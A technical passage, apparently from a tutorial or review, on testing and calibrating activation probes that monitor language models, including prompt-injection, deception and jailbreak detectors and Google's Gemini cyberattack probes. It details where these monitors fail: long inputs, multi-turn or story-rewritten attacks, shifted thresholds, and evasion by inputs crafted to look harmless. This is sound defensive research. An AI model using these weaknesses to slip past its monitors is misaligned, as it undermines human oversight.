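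Pooling helped nearly everywhere, and the pooled outline-trained probe had the best hard accuracy and robustness. The average of the two pooled vectors is the better compromise, because it matches the best ordinary accuracy and its hard accuracy is only two points lower. But on the new backgrounds, no method scored far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of that collapse may come from the threshold. Pasting an object onto a random photograph produces an unusual image, which could shift all the scores together. Computing an AUROC on the same images would show whether this happened. The segmentation score has a different weakness, because it measures almost the same task that the outline-trained probes were trained on.

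Robustness is the least informative of the three on its own. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given change, so it would score about 0.99 on robustness even though it detects nothing.

More training data made the classifiers less dependent on spurious features, but barely changed the difference of means, in which a single counterexample has little weight.

### Clean twins and other concepts

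Text has no background to cut away, so the closest equivalent test for a language model is to count how often the probe fires on clean twins, which are matched texts without the concept, at the threshold it will use. If it fires on most of them, as the standard prompt-injection probes did, it relies on something the twins share with the attacks. If it rarely fires, the shared features aren't enough to trigger it, but it may still rely on features that were removed along with the concept, such as formatting.

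A probe can separate positives from ordinary negatives almost perfectly and still detect only something correlated with its concept. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an injection probe on an agent that operates a computer through screenshots. The probe separated 20 steps with an injection from about 200 clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998. Between the injected steps and a control that the study calls "C-scrambled", the AUROC was 0.489, about chance. The probe's average output was 0.966 on the injected steps and 0.997 on the control, so it flagged both.

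Someone who has built several probes can also run each one on all the other probes' test examples and tabulate how often it fires. The figures below are invented.

| Probe | Pathogen requests | Medical questions | Angry complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen request | 92% | 35% | 2% |
| Medical question | 30% | 90% | 3% |
| Anger | 3% | 2% | 88% |

The 35% suggests that the pathogen probe responds to biology or to the form of a question, so the builder should add medical questions to the probe's negative examples. The 30% may not be an error, because some people who ask about pathogens also ask how to treat an infection. To interpret such a table, someone has to label every test example for every concept, because one example can contain several concepts. In the image probes, "countertop" and "toilet" probably have similar directions because bathrooms contain both.

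Published tables of this kind often show whether probes for one concept work under new conditions, rather than whether they fire on other concepts. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one kind of grammatical error and tested them on others. On average, accuracy was higher on the kind of error a probe was trained on than on other kinds, by 14.0% at the critical region of the sentence and 6.6% at the end. The probes still worked across kinds, which is a success because they were all meant to detect grammaticality. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested probes for the same five hidden concepts under different prompts and fine-tuning methods, so high accuracy away from the diagonal was again the desired result. In a table of different concepts, high firing rates away from the diagonal are a warning sign. Neither study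 reports how often a probe for one concept fires on another.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Another check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that assigned descriptions to one of ten emotions was right 63.6% of the time. With shuffled training labels, its accuracy fell to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A much higher figure would have suggested a fault in the experiment, such as choosing the probe's settings by their accuracy on the test set.

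Passing this check provides little evidence that a probe avoids shortcuts. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the concept and to everything correlated with it, so a probe that relies entirely on text length would also fall to chance.

A more demanding version comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar is no help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

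selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo, because a probe that flexible can memorise almost any assignment of tags. With only 10 hidden units, the network still scored 97.2% on the real task, but its control accuracy dropped to 80.6%.

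Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Later researchers disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike language, because "love" would always have the same tag, and that the best solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model had random weights. If the control measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, the choice of model shouldn't have mattered. Control tasks are still in use. *Geometrically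 Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) subtracts a control-task score from the real task's score when tracking how a model learns concepts during training.

For a concept monitor, low selectivity suggests that the probe could have memorised the names of particular pathogens. High selectivity addresses only that concern. For example, the regression on seven conversation statistics, described earlier, takes no words as input, so it couldn't memorise a vocabulary. It would be highly selective by this definition, even though it detects only position and length.

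### Random directions

A random direction in activation space is an even weaker baseline. In the earlier example, each activation has 4,096 numbers, each with a variance of 1, and the class centres are 5 units apart. Along a random direction, the centres are typically only about 5/√4,096 = 0.08 units apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.52. The best of 1,000 random directions would reach about 0.57. A probe that can't beat those figures has found nothing, but nearly any probe trained on real labels will beat them, whether it detects the concept or something correlated with it. In real activations, a few large entries can make some random directions do much better.

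A stricter test compares the probe with directions trained the same way on an unrelated concept or on random groups of examples. The evaluation-awareness probes described earlier did badly on this test, because some unrelated directions scored higher than the best of them.

Many directions together can preserve most of the information in an activation, whatever they are named. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied image classifiers that first score a picture on a list of named concepts and then choose a category from those scores alone. When both steps were linear, the models stayed above 85% accuracy on 100 categories even after the researchers replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs". Two linear steps amount to a single linear step, so the classifier can be accurate even if the names are meaningless. The result shows that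 accurate final decisions can't validate the concept scores they are based on, though the study didn't test a single probe against a random direction.

### A classifier that sees only word counts

If word counts alone predict the label, the test set can't show whether a probe detects anything more than word choice. The usual baseline is a classifier on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give more weight to rare ones. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). It did worse on sentiment, where word order matters, as in "not bad".

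The emotion probe from *From Encoding to Generation* reached 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for the word-count baseline. Chance accuracy was 10%, so the baseline recovered about five-sixths of the probe's accuracy above chance. Only the remaining nine points are evidence of something that word counts can't supply. The probe doesn't necessarily rely on words for five-sixths of its decisions, though, since two detectors can give the same answers for different reasons.

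*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a probe that passed more clearly. A word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the probe on other data sets. Testing on new data makes this comparison more informative, because the words that indicate the label in one data set are often absent from another. Even so, a probe could pass by recognising synonyms of the training words.

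The word-count baseline needs enough labelled data for a fair comparison with the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts and 0.836 with 500. A probe may need fewer labels because it starts from a trained model's activations, so a comparison at 500 labels can make its advantage over word counts look larger than it would be with more data.

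A baseline can also use information other than words. Kale and Vishwanath note that for the computer-using agent above, a classifier given only metadata reached an AUROC of 1.000. They recommend reporting a baseline that doesn't use the model alongside every injection-probe result.

### Searching for false positives

All the checks so far use negatives prepared in advance. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, instead searched for inputs that would make each detector fail. Each detector was a single sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to respond to reasoning.

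They began by contrasting two kinds of text, as a probe builder would. The positives were worked solutions and answers with explicit reasoning, and the negatives were general web text. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning data set, they kept the 100 features whose activation differed most between the positives and the negatives.

They then inserted a few of the words that most activated a feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least a fifth of a standard deviation. That range includes some weak effects, because the threshold was low and each feature's result was the strongest from several ways of inserting the words.

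From the features that survived, they took up to 20 per combination, 248 in all, and gave each to the language model Gemini 3 Pro along with examples that activated it. The search ran in a loop:

1. Gemini proposed what the feature was really detecting, such as a conversational opening.
2. It wrote texts with that pattern but without reasoning. A text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half the maximum seen on reasoning text.
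3. It paraphrased real reasoning in a different style. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.
4. The loop stopped after three false positives and three misses, or after ten rounds.

One false positive was a complaint that began "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise". Other features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". Gemini then reviewed all the evidence for each of the 248 features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. It concluded with high confidence that 236 detected something else.

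This standard is severe, and a feature with a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary text might well fail it. Three counterexamples show that errors exist, but not how common they are. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, and some of its labels are debatable, since a complaint about a coffee machine can contain reasons. Running a detector known to be good through the same loop would show whether anything can pass.

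The result may not fully apply to trained probes. Ma and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the sparsity penalty tends to keep a stable cue such as the word "wait" and to suppress variation spread over many directions. They say reasoning may be distributed in this way. A linear probe can combine thousands of weak signals, but one trained on the same contrast could also use the same shortcuts.

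A probe's builder can easily adapt the search by replacing the activation limits with the probe's own threshold, having people check the labels of the successful counterexamples, and recording the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because the builder should respond differently to three false positives in ten attempts than to three in 3,000.

### Reversing the meaning

Another test changes a text's meaning but keeps most of its words. For example, a probe for pathogen requests should fire on a question about how to grow a bacterium but not on one about how to stop it from growing.

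*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) introduces such a test, PA-CCS, for Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS trains a probe without labels by appending "Yes" and "No" to each statement and searching for a direction that gives the two versions confident probabilities that add up to one.

PA-CCS applies the probe to a safe statement and its harmful opposite. That yields four probabilities: S_yes and S_no for the safe statement, and H_yes and H_no for the harmful one. A consistent probe should treat "yes" to one statement like "no" to the other. *Polar consistency* measures departures from this:

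PC = ½[(S_yes − H_no)² + (S_no − H_yes)²] × sign(S_yes − H_yes) × sign(H_no − S_no).

The *contradiction index* measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = S_yes × H_yes + S_no × H_no.

If the four probabilities, in the order above, are 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89, PC is 0.001 and CI is 0.17, both close to the ideal of zero. If they are 0.74, 0.26, 0.84 and 0.46, the probe outputs "yes" for both statements, and PC is −0.21 and CI is 0.74.

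These two measures do not show whether a probe separates safe statements from harmful ones. A probe that consistently scores the harmful statement higher gets nearly the same values as one that consistently scores the safe statement higher, and a probe that outputs zero for everything gets a perfect score of zero on both measures. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore also measured how accurately the probe separates the two kinds of statement, and analysed only results with an accuracy of at least 0.625.

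The main control replaces the word "not" with the meaningless "ttt". In the data set built from negations, "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so its presence hardly predicts the label. If the scores stayed about the same after the replacement, the probe must have been using something other than the negation. In the larger of the 16 models, the replacement changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average, while switching between negated and rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073.

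This is good evidence that the probes on those models respond to negation, but weaker evidence that they represent harm. A direction that tracks whether a statement is true would also reverse when someone adds "not". Distinguishing harm from truth would require testing the probes on harmful statements that are true and harmless statements that are false.

### What passing cannot show

A probe may correctly reject every negative example that people thought to test and still fire on another kind of harmless text. Each test rules out one explanation for the probe's success, but the number of possible explanations is unlimited. Even a search led by a language model covers only the hypotheses that the model generates.

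A probe that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some later, even on a kind of text that its builder thought to test. If it raises none on n independent examples, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. For 300 medical questions the limit is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions with no false alarms. The limit applies only to questions from the same source as those tested.

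Reading the highest-scoring harmless inputs in a random sample of real traffic can reveal false positives that nobody anticipated. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected their false positives in much the same way. The sample will still lack rare kinds of text and deliberate evasion. Kale and Vishwanath point out that an attacker who knows about a probe can search for inputs that make the activations look harmless, and their own tests don't cover such attacks.

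## Setting thresholds and checking calibration

A probe that passes these tests still needs a threshold to flag inputs. Most builders choose one by threshold calibration. They score a control set of inputs without the concept, decide what false-positive rate they can accept, and set the threshold so that this share of the controls scores above it. With 1,000 controls and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 11th-highest score, which ten controls exceed.

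This procedure needs no positives, so it works even for a concept with only three known examples. But the controls must lack the concept. Suppose a labeller missed that five of the ten controls above the cutoff are requests for help with a pathogen. The probe's actual false-positive rate is then about 0.5%, and the cutoff is stricter than the builder intended, so the probe misses more requests.

### How many controls a cutoff needs

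The limit of about 3/n in the previous section is the false-positive rate at which a probe has a 5% chance of raising no alarm on n independent negatives. If the true false-positive rate is p, that chance is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The calculation requires independent negatives. Messages in the same conversation tend to get similar scores, so 300 messages from 30 conversations may count for little more than 30 independent negatives.

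A cutoff chosen from the controls is uncertain for the same reason. In the example with 1,000 controls, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. Gao allows for this by choosing the lowest cutoff that keeps the actual rate within the budget with 95% confidence. With 372 controls and a 5% budget, the simple procedure lets 18 controls exceed the cutoff, and Gao's stricter rule lets 11.

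The rule needs at least log 0.05 / log(1 − budget) negatives, which is 29 for a 10% budget, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. In a test on web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 suitable negatives, so the rule gave no threshold even though the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

*Conformal prediction* offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer controls. For a new input with score s, the builder calculates

p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least s) / (n + 1)

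and flags the input if this is at most α, the target rate. If a new negative comes from the same source as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the false-positive rate is at most α. With 99 controls and a target of 1%, the detector flags only inputs that score above every control.

This guarantee holds on average over the control sets the builder might have drawn. Any single set of 99 controls has a 37% chance (0.99^99) of giving a threshold whose actual false positive rate exceeds 1%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies the method to language-model classifiers that detect phishing, and notes that the method sets the threshold but doesn't improve how the classifier ranks inputs.

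Both guarantees assume that later negatives resemble the controls. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms produced the 18.7% rate mentioned earlier. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the probability of a rate that high would have been 0.17%. More calibration data of the same kind wouldn't have fixed the mismatch.

### What a rate on ordinary chats says about other inputs

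Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a deception probe and set its cutoff to flag 1% of ordinary chats. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe and could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code.

The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, but the code set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the control replies. When Cooney and colleagues instead set the cutoff so that 1% of control replies exceeded it, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

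Reply length is one possible reason for such a large change. Suppose 20 of 1,000 control replies have ten tokens each and an average score of 3. The other 980 have 300 tokens each, and none of their tokens scores above 2. The short replies supply less than 0.1% of all tokens, so the 99th percentile of token scores is at most 2. All 20 short replies average above that cutoff, so the false-positive rate for replies is at least 2% instead of the intended 1%.

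Even a correctly calculated cutoff fixes the false positive rate only for inputs like the controls. The controls here were replies to Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, so the rate measured on them is little guide to how often the probe would flag honest role-play or harmless fiction. The general deception probe described earlier flagged both.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether jailbreak detectors keep the same false positive rate when the inputs change. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals and one that uses only the text, on four language models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

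The table shows how one of the detectors, a linear probe, performed on ToxicChat, another set of real-user prompts, before and after the researchers reset its threshold using prompts from ToxicChat. The detection rates are averages over 12 types of jailbreak.

| Model | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged, Dolly cutoff | Attacks detected, Dolly cutoff | Attacks detected, ToxicChat 5% cutoff | Attacks detected, ToxicChat 1% cutoff |
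|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The choice of controls explains more of the high false positive rate than their small number does, since with 200 controls, chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. The controls came from Dolly, as did 300 of the 800 harmless prompts used to train the probe. The probe had learned to give such prompts low scores, so the cutoff calculated from the controls was too low for other harmless text. A builder can avoid this by taking the controls from the traffic the probe will monitor.

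Resetting the cutoff brought the false-positive rate close to its target, but recall fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. Much of the apparent recall at the first cutoff had depended on a false-positive rate two to four times the stated one.

A small change in the cutoff can also greatly change how many attacks of one kind a detector catches. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK, which compares prompts with stored examples at each layer, caught 11% of one type of jailbreak when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%. These jailbreaks had nearly the same text, so their scores were close together.

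A threshold that produces no false positives on the calibration controls can still produce them on new controls. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a detector that compares texts and doesn't use activations. It raised no alarms on 192 calibration controls, which by the 3/n rule suggests a false positive rate below 1.6%. After the researchers changed the request templates and source formats, the detector flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's on 192 new controls.

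### Separate rates for each kind of negative

Suppose a probe with a fixed cutoff flags 0.1% of random negatives and 10% of matched ones. On a test set with 900 random and 100 matched negatives, its overall false-positive rate is about 1.1%. At the company that sells software to biologists, where one harmless message in six is on topic, the rate would be 1.75%. On a general chatbot, where one in a hundred is on topic, it would be 0.2%.

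Builders should report separate false positive rates for random, matched and near-miss negatives, along with the number of examples used to measure each. A reader can then estimate the overall rate for any mix of traffic by multiplying each rate by that kind's share and adding the results. Each kind needs its own sample, because finding no false positives among 300 random negatives doesn't show how high the rate could be for near misses.

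A pooled rate can also hide where false alarms are concentrated. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor that read only the visible text falsely flagged two of 75 negative cases (2.7%). Both came from the Slack application, where they made up 14.3% of the negatives. Two false alarms are too few to estimate Slack's rate reliably, but they are a reason to collect more negatives there.

The detection rate at a fixed cutoff also varies between types of attack. With the 5% cutoff from ToxicChat, the linear probe on Llama-2 detected 70.5% of attacks on average but only 0.2% of SAA attacks, which add a suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the linear probe detected no SAA attacks.

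### Combining token scores into one alarm

Probes on language models often score every token, and each score can be a false alarm. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless 1,000-token text has a 63% chance of at least one. Monitoring more concepts also increases false alarms. Fifty independent probes that each flag 1% of harmless texts would together flag about 39% of them.

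Real token scores aren't independent. Gao notes that without knowing how they are related, one can say only that the false positive rate per text lies between the rate per token and that rate multiplied by the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens at 0.1%, the range is 0.1% to 100%. It is more useful to calculate one score for each whole control text and set the cutoff on those scores.

A builder can keep the total false positive rate for 50 concepts below 1%, however the concepts are related, by keeping each probe's rate below 0.02%. By the 3/n rule, supporting a rate that low takes about 15,000 control texts with no false positives.

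#### Mean and maximum

Aggregation, the rule that combines token scores into a text score, affects which texts the probe gets wrong. Suppose each token in a 1,000-token text without the concept has a random score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In another text of the same length, the concept adds 5 to the scores of ten tokens. This raises the average score by 0.05, which is about 1.6 times the average's standard deviation. The maximum score separates the two texts more clearly, since it is usually about 3.2 without the concept and above 5 with it.

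If the concept instead adds 0.2 to every token, the average rises by 6.3 standard deviations and the maximum by only 0.2. Averaging therefore works better for weak evidence spread over a whole text, and taking the maximum works better for strong evidence in a short passage. The last token's score works in either case only if the network has carried the relevant information to that token.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared these rules on images and text. A network splits an image into patches and processes them as tokens, so the same methods apply to both. The table gives F1 scores for linear concept probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The first three data sets contain images and the rest contain text. The CLS column uses an activation that represents the whole sample, and the "asking" column gives the scores from asking the model whether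 the concept was present.

| Data set | Last token | Mean | CLS | Asking the model | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

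The maximum did best on all six. Goldberg and colleagues attribute this to a small group of very high-scoring tokens they call SuperActivators. On OpenSurfaces, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens without it, but most images with the concept had at least one token above that level. The researchers prove, for a simplified attention head, that when scores are skewed upwards, attention widens the gaps between high-scoring tokens faster than the gaps between the rest.

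They also tried a *tail-based* cutoff, set so that only a chosen fraction of the tokens labelled with the concept exceed it. A sample counts as positive if any of its tokens exceeds the cutoff. For most concepts, F1 peaked when only the top 5 to 10% of the labelled tokens passed. A lower cutoff let in too many tokens without the concept. Fixing the fraction at 10% beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight data sets, and the confidence intervals overlapped on the eighth.

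These results favour the maximum for finding concepts in ordinary photographs and texts, but they don't show its false-positive rate at a fixed budget. Goldberg and colleagues chose the main cutoffs to maximize F1 on validation examples from the same data sets, so the experiments didn't test whether a cutoff would still work on much longer inputs.

Using the maximum token score produces more false positives as texts get longer. In the example with random scores, a cutoff of 4 flags about 3% of 1,000-token texts without the concept. At 900,000 tokens, about 28 tokens exceed the cutoff by chance, so the probe flags practically every text. Using the average instead makes the probe miss a few high-scoring tokens in a long text. Ten tokens with an extra score of 5 raise the average of a 900,000-token text by less than 0.0001.

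### The Gemini probes

Both problems appeared when Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash with short prompts, multi-turn conversations, and coding prompts padded with software to an average of more than 900,000 tokens.

The researchers chose each cutoff by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. Allowing one more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts was therefore acceptable only if it reduced missed attacks by more than ten percentage points. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, these weights would make each missed attack count about 100 times as much as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt.

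The validation data used to set the cutoffs contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. It included no harmless cybersecurity questions, longer conversations or very long prompts, so the tests on these show how well each cutoff works on kinds of input not used to set it. In the table, "flagged" columns refer to harmless inputs and "missed" columns to attacks.

| Detector | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn security talk flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
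|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, maximum of moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 2.7% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, long training data | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
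| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe that averaged over tokens flagged few long ordinary prompts but missed nearly all long attacks. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had nearly the same problem because hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can together receive most of the weight. Switching the trained attention probe to maximum scores eliminated missed attacks on long inputs but caused false alarms on 44% of long ordinary prompts.

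The rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages. One extreme token therefore has less influence than under a plain maximum, and the rest of a long text doesn't dilute the score of a short harmful passage. This design kept both error rates on long inputs at about 3% or less, even though the training data contained no long examples.

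Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked about as well. It cut the share of long attacks the probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. The architecture stayed the same, so the improvement came from the data. The researchers conclude that broad generalization needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

Neither remedy solved the other shifts. The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The probe's training data included multi-turn examples, so training on a kind of input doesn't guarantee low error on it.

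The multi-turn false-positive rates are also imprecise. All the published values are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had 61 harmless conversations. If so, the rolling-window probe's 11.5% means 7 false alarms, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 22%.

#### Adding a prompted classifier

The researchers also combined probes with a prompted classifier, a language model that reads the text and follows instructions about what to flag. The probe accepts inputs that score below a lower cutoff, flags those that score above an upper one, and leaves the rest to the language model. A probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier because it reuses activations Gemini has already computed, so nearly all the cost comes from the inputs sent to the language model.

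Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting also beat Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Sending Flash more than the best share of inputs raised the error. This can happen because the two detectors make different mistakes. For example, Flash flagged 14% of short harmless cybersecurity questions, while the rolling-window probe flagged 7%.

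The size of the benefit is uncertain because most confidence intervals overlapped and the researchers used the test results to pick the best points on the cost curve. The cost saving is much clearer than the error reduction. The combination also can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, since attacks that score below the lower cutoff never reach the language model.

### Turning scores into probabilities

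Threshold calibration controls how often a probe flags negatives, but it doesn't show how likely a flagged input is to have the concept. That requires probability calibration. With probability calibration, about 90% of the inputs that a probe scores at 90% have the concept.

A probe trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives can be calibrated for that mix and badly wrong in use. As shown earlier, an ideal probe's odds are the ratio of positives to negatives in training, multiplied by the density ratio p₁/p₀. The base-rate correction replaces the training ratio with the one in real traffic:

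corrected odds = output odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π_train/(1 − π_train)].

Here π is the share of real inputs that have the concept, and π_train is the share in training. When the training classes are equal in size, the training ratio is 1. An output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so if one input in 1,000 has the concept, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/999 = 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%. The same effect gave the monitor in the first section a precision of only 8%. The original output has to reach 99.9% for the corrected probability to reach 50%.

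The correction lowers every score by 6.9, so the ranking doesn't change. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate π, so a builder who doesn't know π can still set a threshold for a target false-positive rate, but she can't give calibrated probabilities.

The correction also assumes that positives and negatives in deployment look like the ones in training. If a builder trains on matched negatives but most of the traffic is unrelated to the topic, the density ratio is wrong for that traffic, and adding a constant to every score can't fix it.

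#### Measuring calibration

A *reliability diagram* groups inputs by the probe's output and plots the share that have the concept against the average output in each group. A calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes the diagram:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of inputs in the group) × |average output − share with the concept|.

Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for 100 inputs, of which 60 have the concept, and 0.05 for another 900, of which 45 have it. The gaps between the probe's output and the actual fraction with the concept are 0.3 and 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the inputs gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.03.

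The *Brier score* is the average of (output − label)², where the label is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. It is about 0.076 in this example. Unlike ECE, it also depends on how well the probe separates the classes. The two measures can still rank methods in the same order. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a linear probe with models' stated confidence, and its ECE results are consistent with its Brier scores.

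Both measures can look excellent when the concept is rare. If one input in 1,000 has the concept, a detector that outputs 0.001 for everything has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.000999, although it detects nothing. Even with perfectly calibrated outputs, the monitor from the first section, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, could lower the Brier score only to about 0.000926. A builder should check calibration separately among the highest-scoring inputs, because those are the ones a reviewer will see.

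#### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

If a probe's outputs don't match observed frequencies, a builder can fit a correction on labelled examples. *Platt scaling* replaces the score s with σ(as + c) and fits a and c by logistic regression. If the labelled examples have the same base rate as the real traffic, c includes the base-rate correction. As long as a is positive, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

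*Isotonic regression* can follow any curve that never falls as the score rises. It averages neighbouring labels wherever they are out of order. If four inputs, from lowest to highest score, have labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, the corrected outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) notes that this method can correct errors that don't fit a sigmoid curve, but has more variance than Platt scaling.

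Isotonic regression also gives different inputs the same output, as it did with the middle two. For a monitor, this can make some false-positive rates unreachable. If 3% of negatives share the highest output, any cutoff on the corrected outputs flags either no negatives or at least 3% of them. A monitor can avoid this by applying the cutoff to the original score and using the corrected output only as a probability.

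*Pinocchio* (2026) estimates, without using activations, whether a language model's answers are correct. Platt scaling with about 100 labels reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.271 to 0.050. In a separate comparison, isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.096 to 0.063 but introduced ties between scores. For a concept found in one input in 1,000, 100 randomly drawn labels would help much less because they would usually include no positives.

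Testing a correction on the labels used to fit it doesn't fairly measure how well it works. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* splits its held-out medical questions in half, fits both corrections on one half and measures ECE on the other. It repeats this for four styles of writing, since a correction that works on textbook questions may fail on clinical notes.

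### Hard negatives and a common score scale

Some training negatives can make scores easier to compare across inputs without improving search rankings. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) trained networks to turn sentences into vectors so that a term such as "democracy" lies close to its definition. Two versions differed only in whether training included hard negatives, such as a definition with "not" inserted or a key word replaced by its opposite.

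| Measure | Without hard negatives | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Right definition among the ten closest | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| AUROC for matching and non-matching pairs | 0.769 | 0.961 |
| AUROC for definitions and their negations | 0.528 | 0.984 |

Mohr and colleagues describe this as better calibration without better ranking. But they measure calibration with AUROC, which is also a measure of ranking and doesn't test whether an output of 90% is right 90% of the time. They use "ranking" for ordering the candidates for one term and "calibration" for ordering pairs from all terms together.

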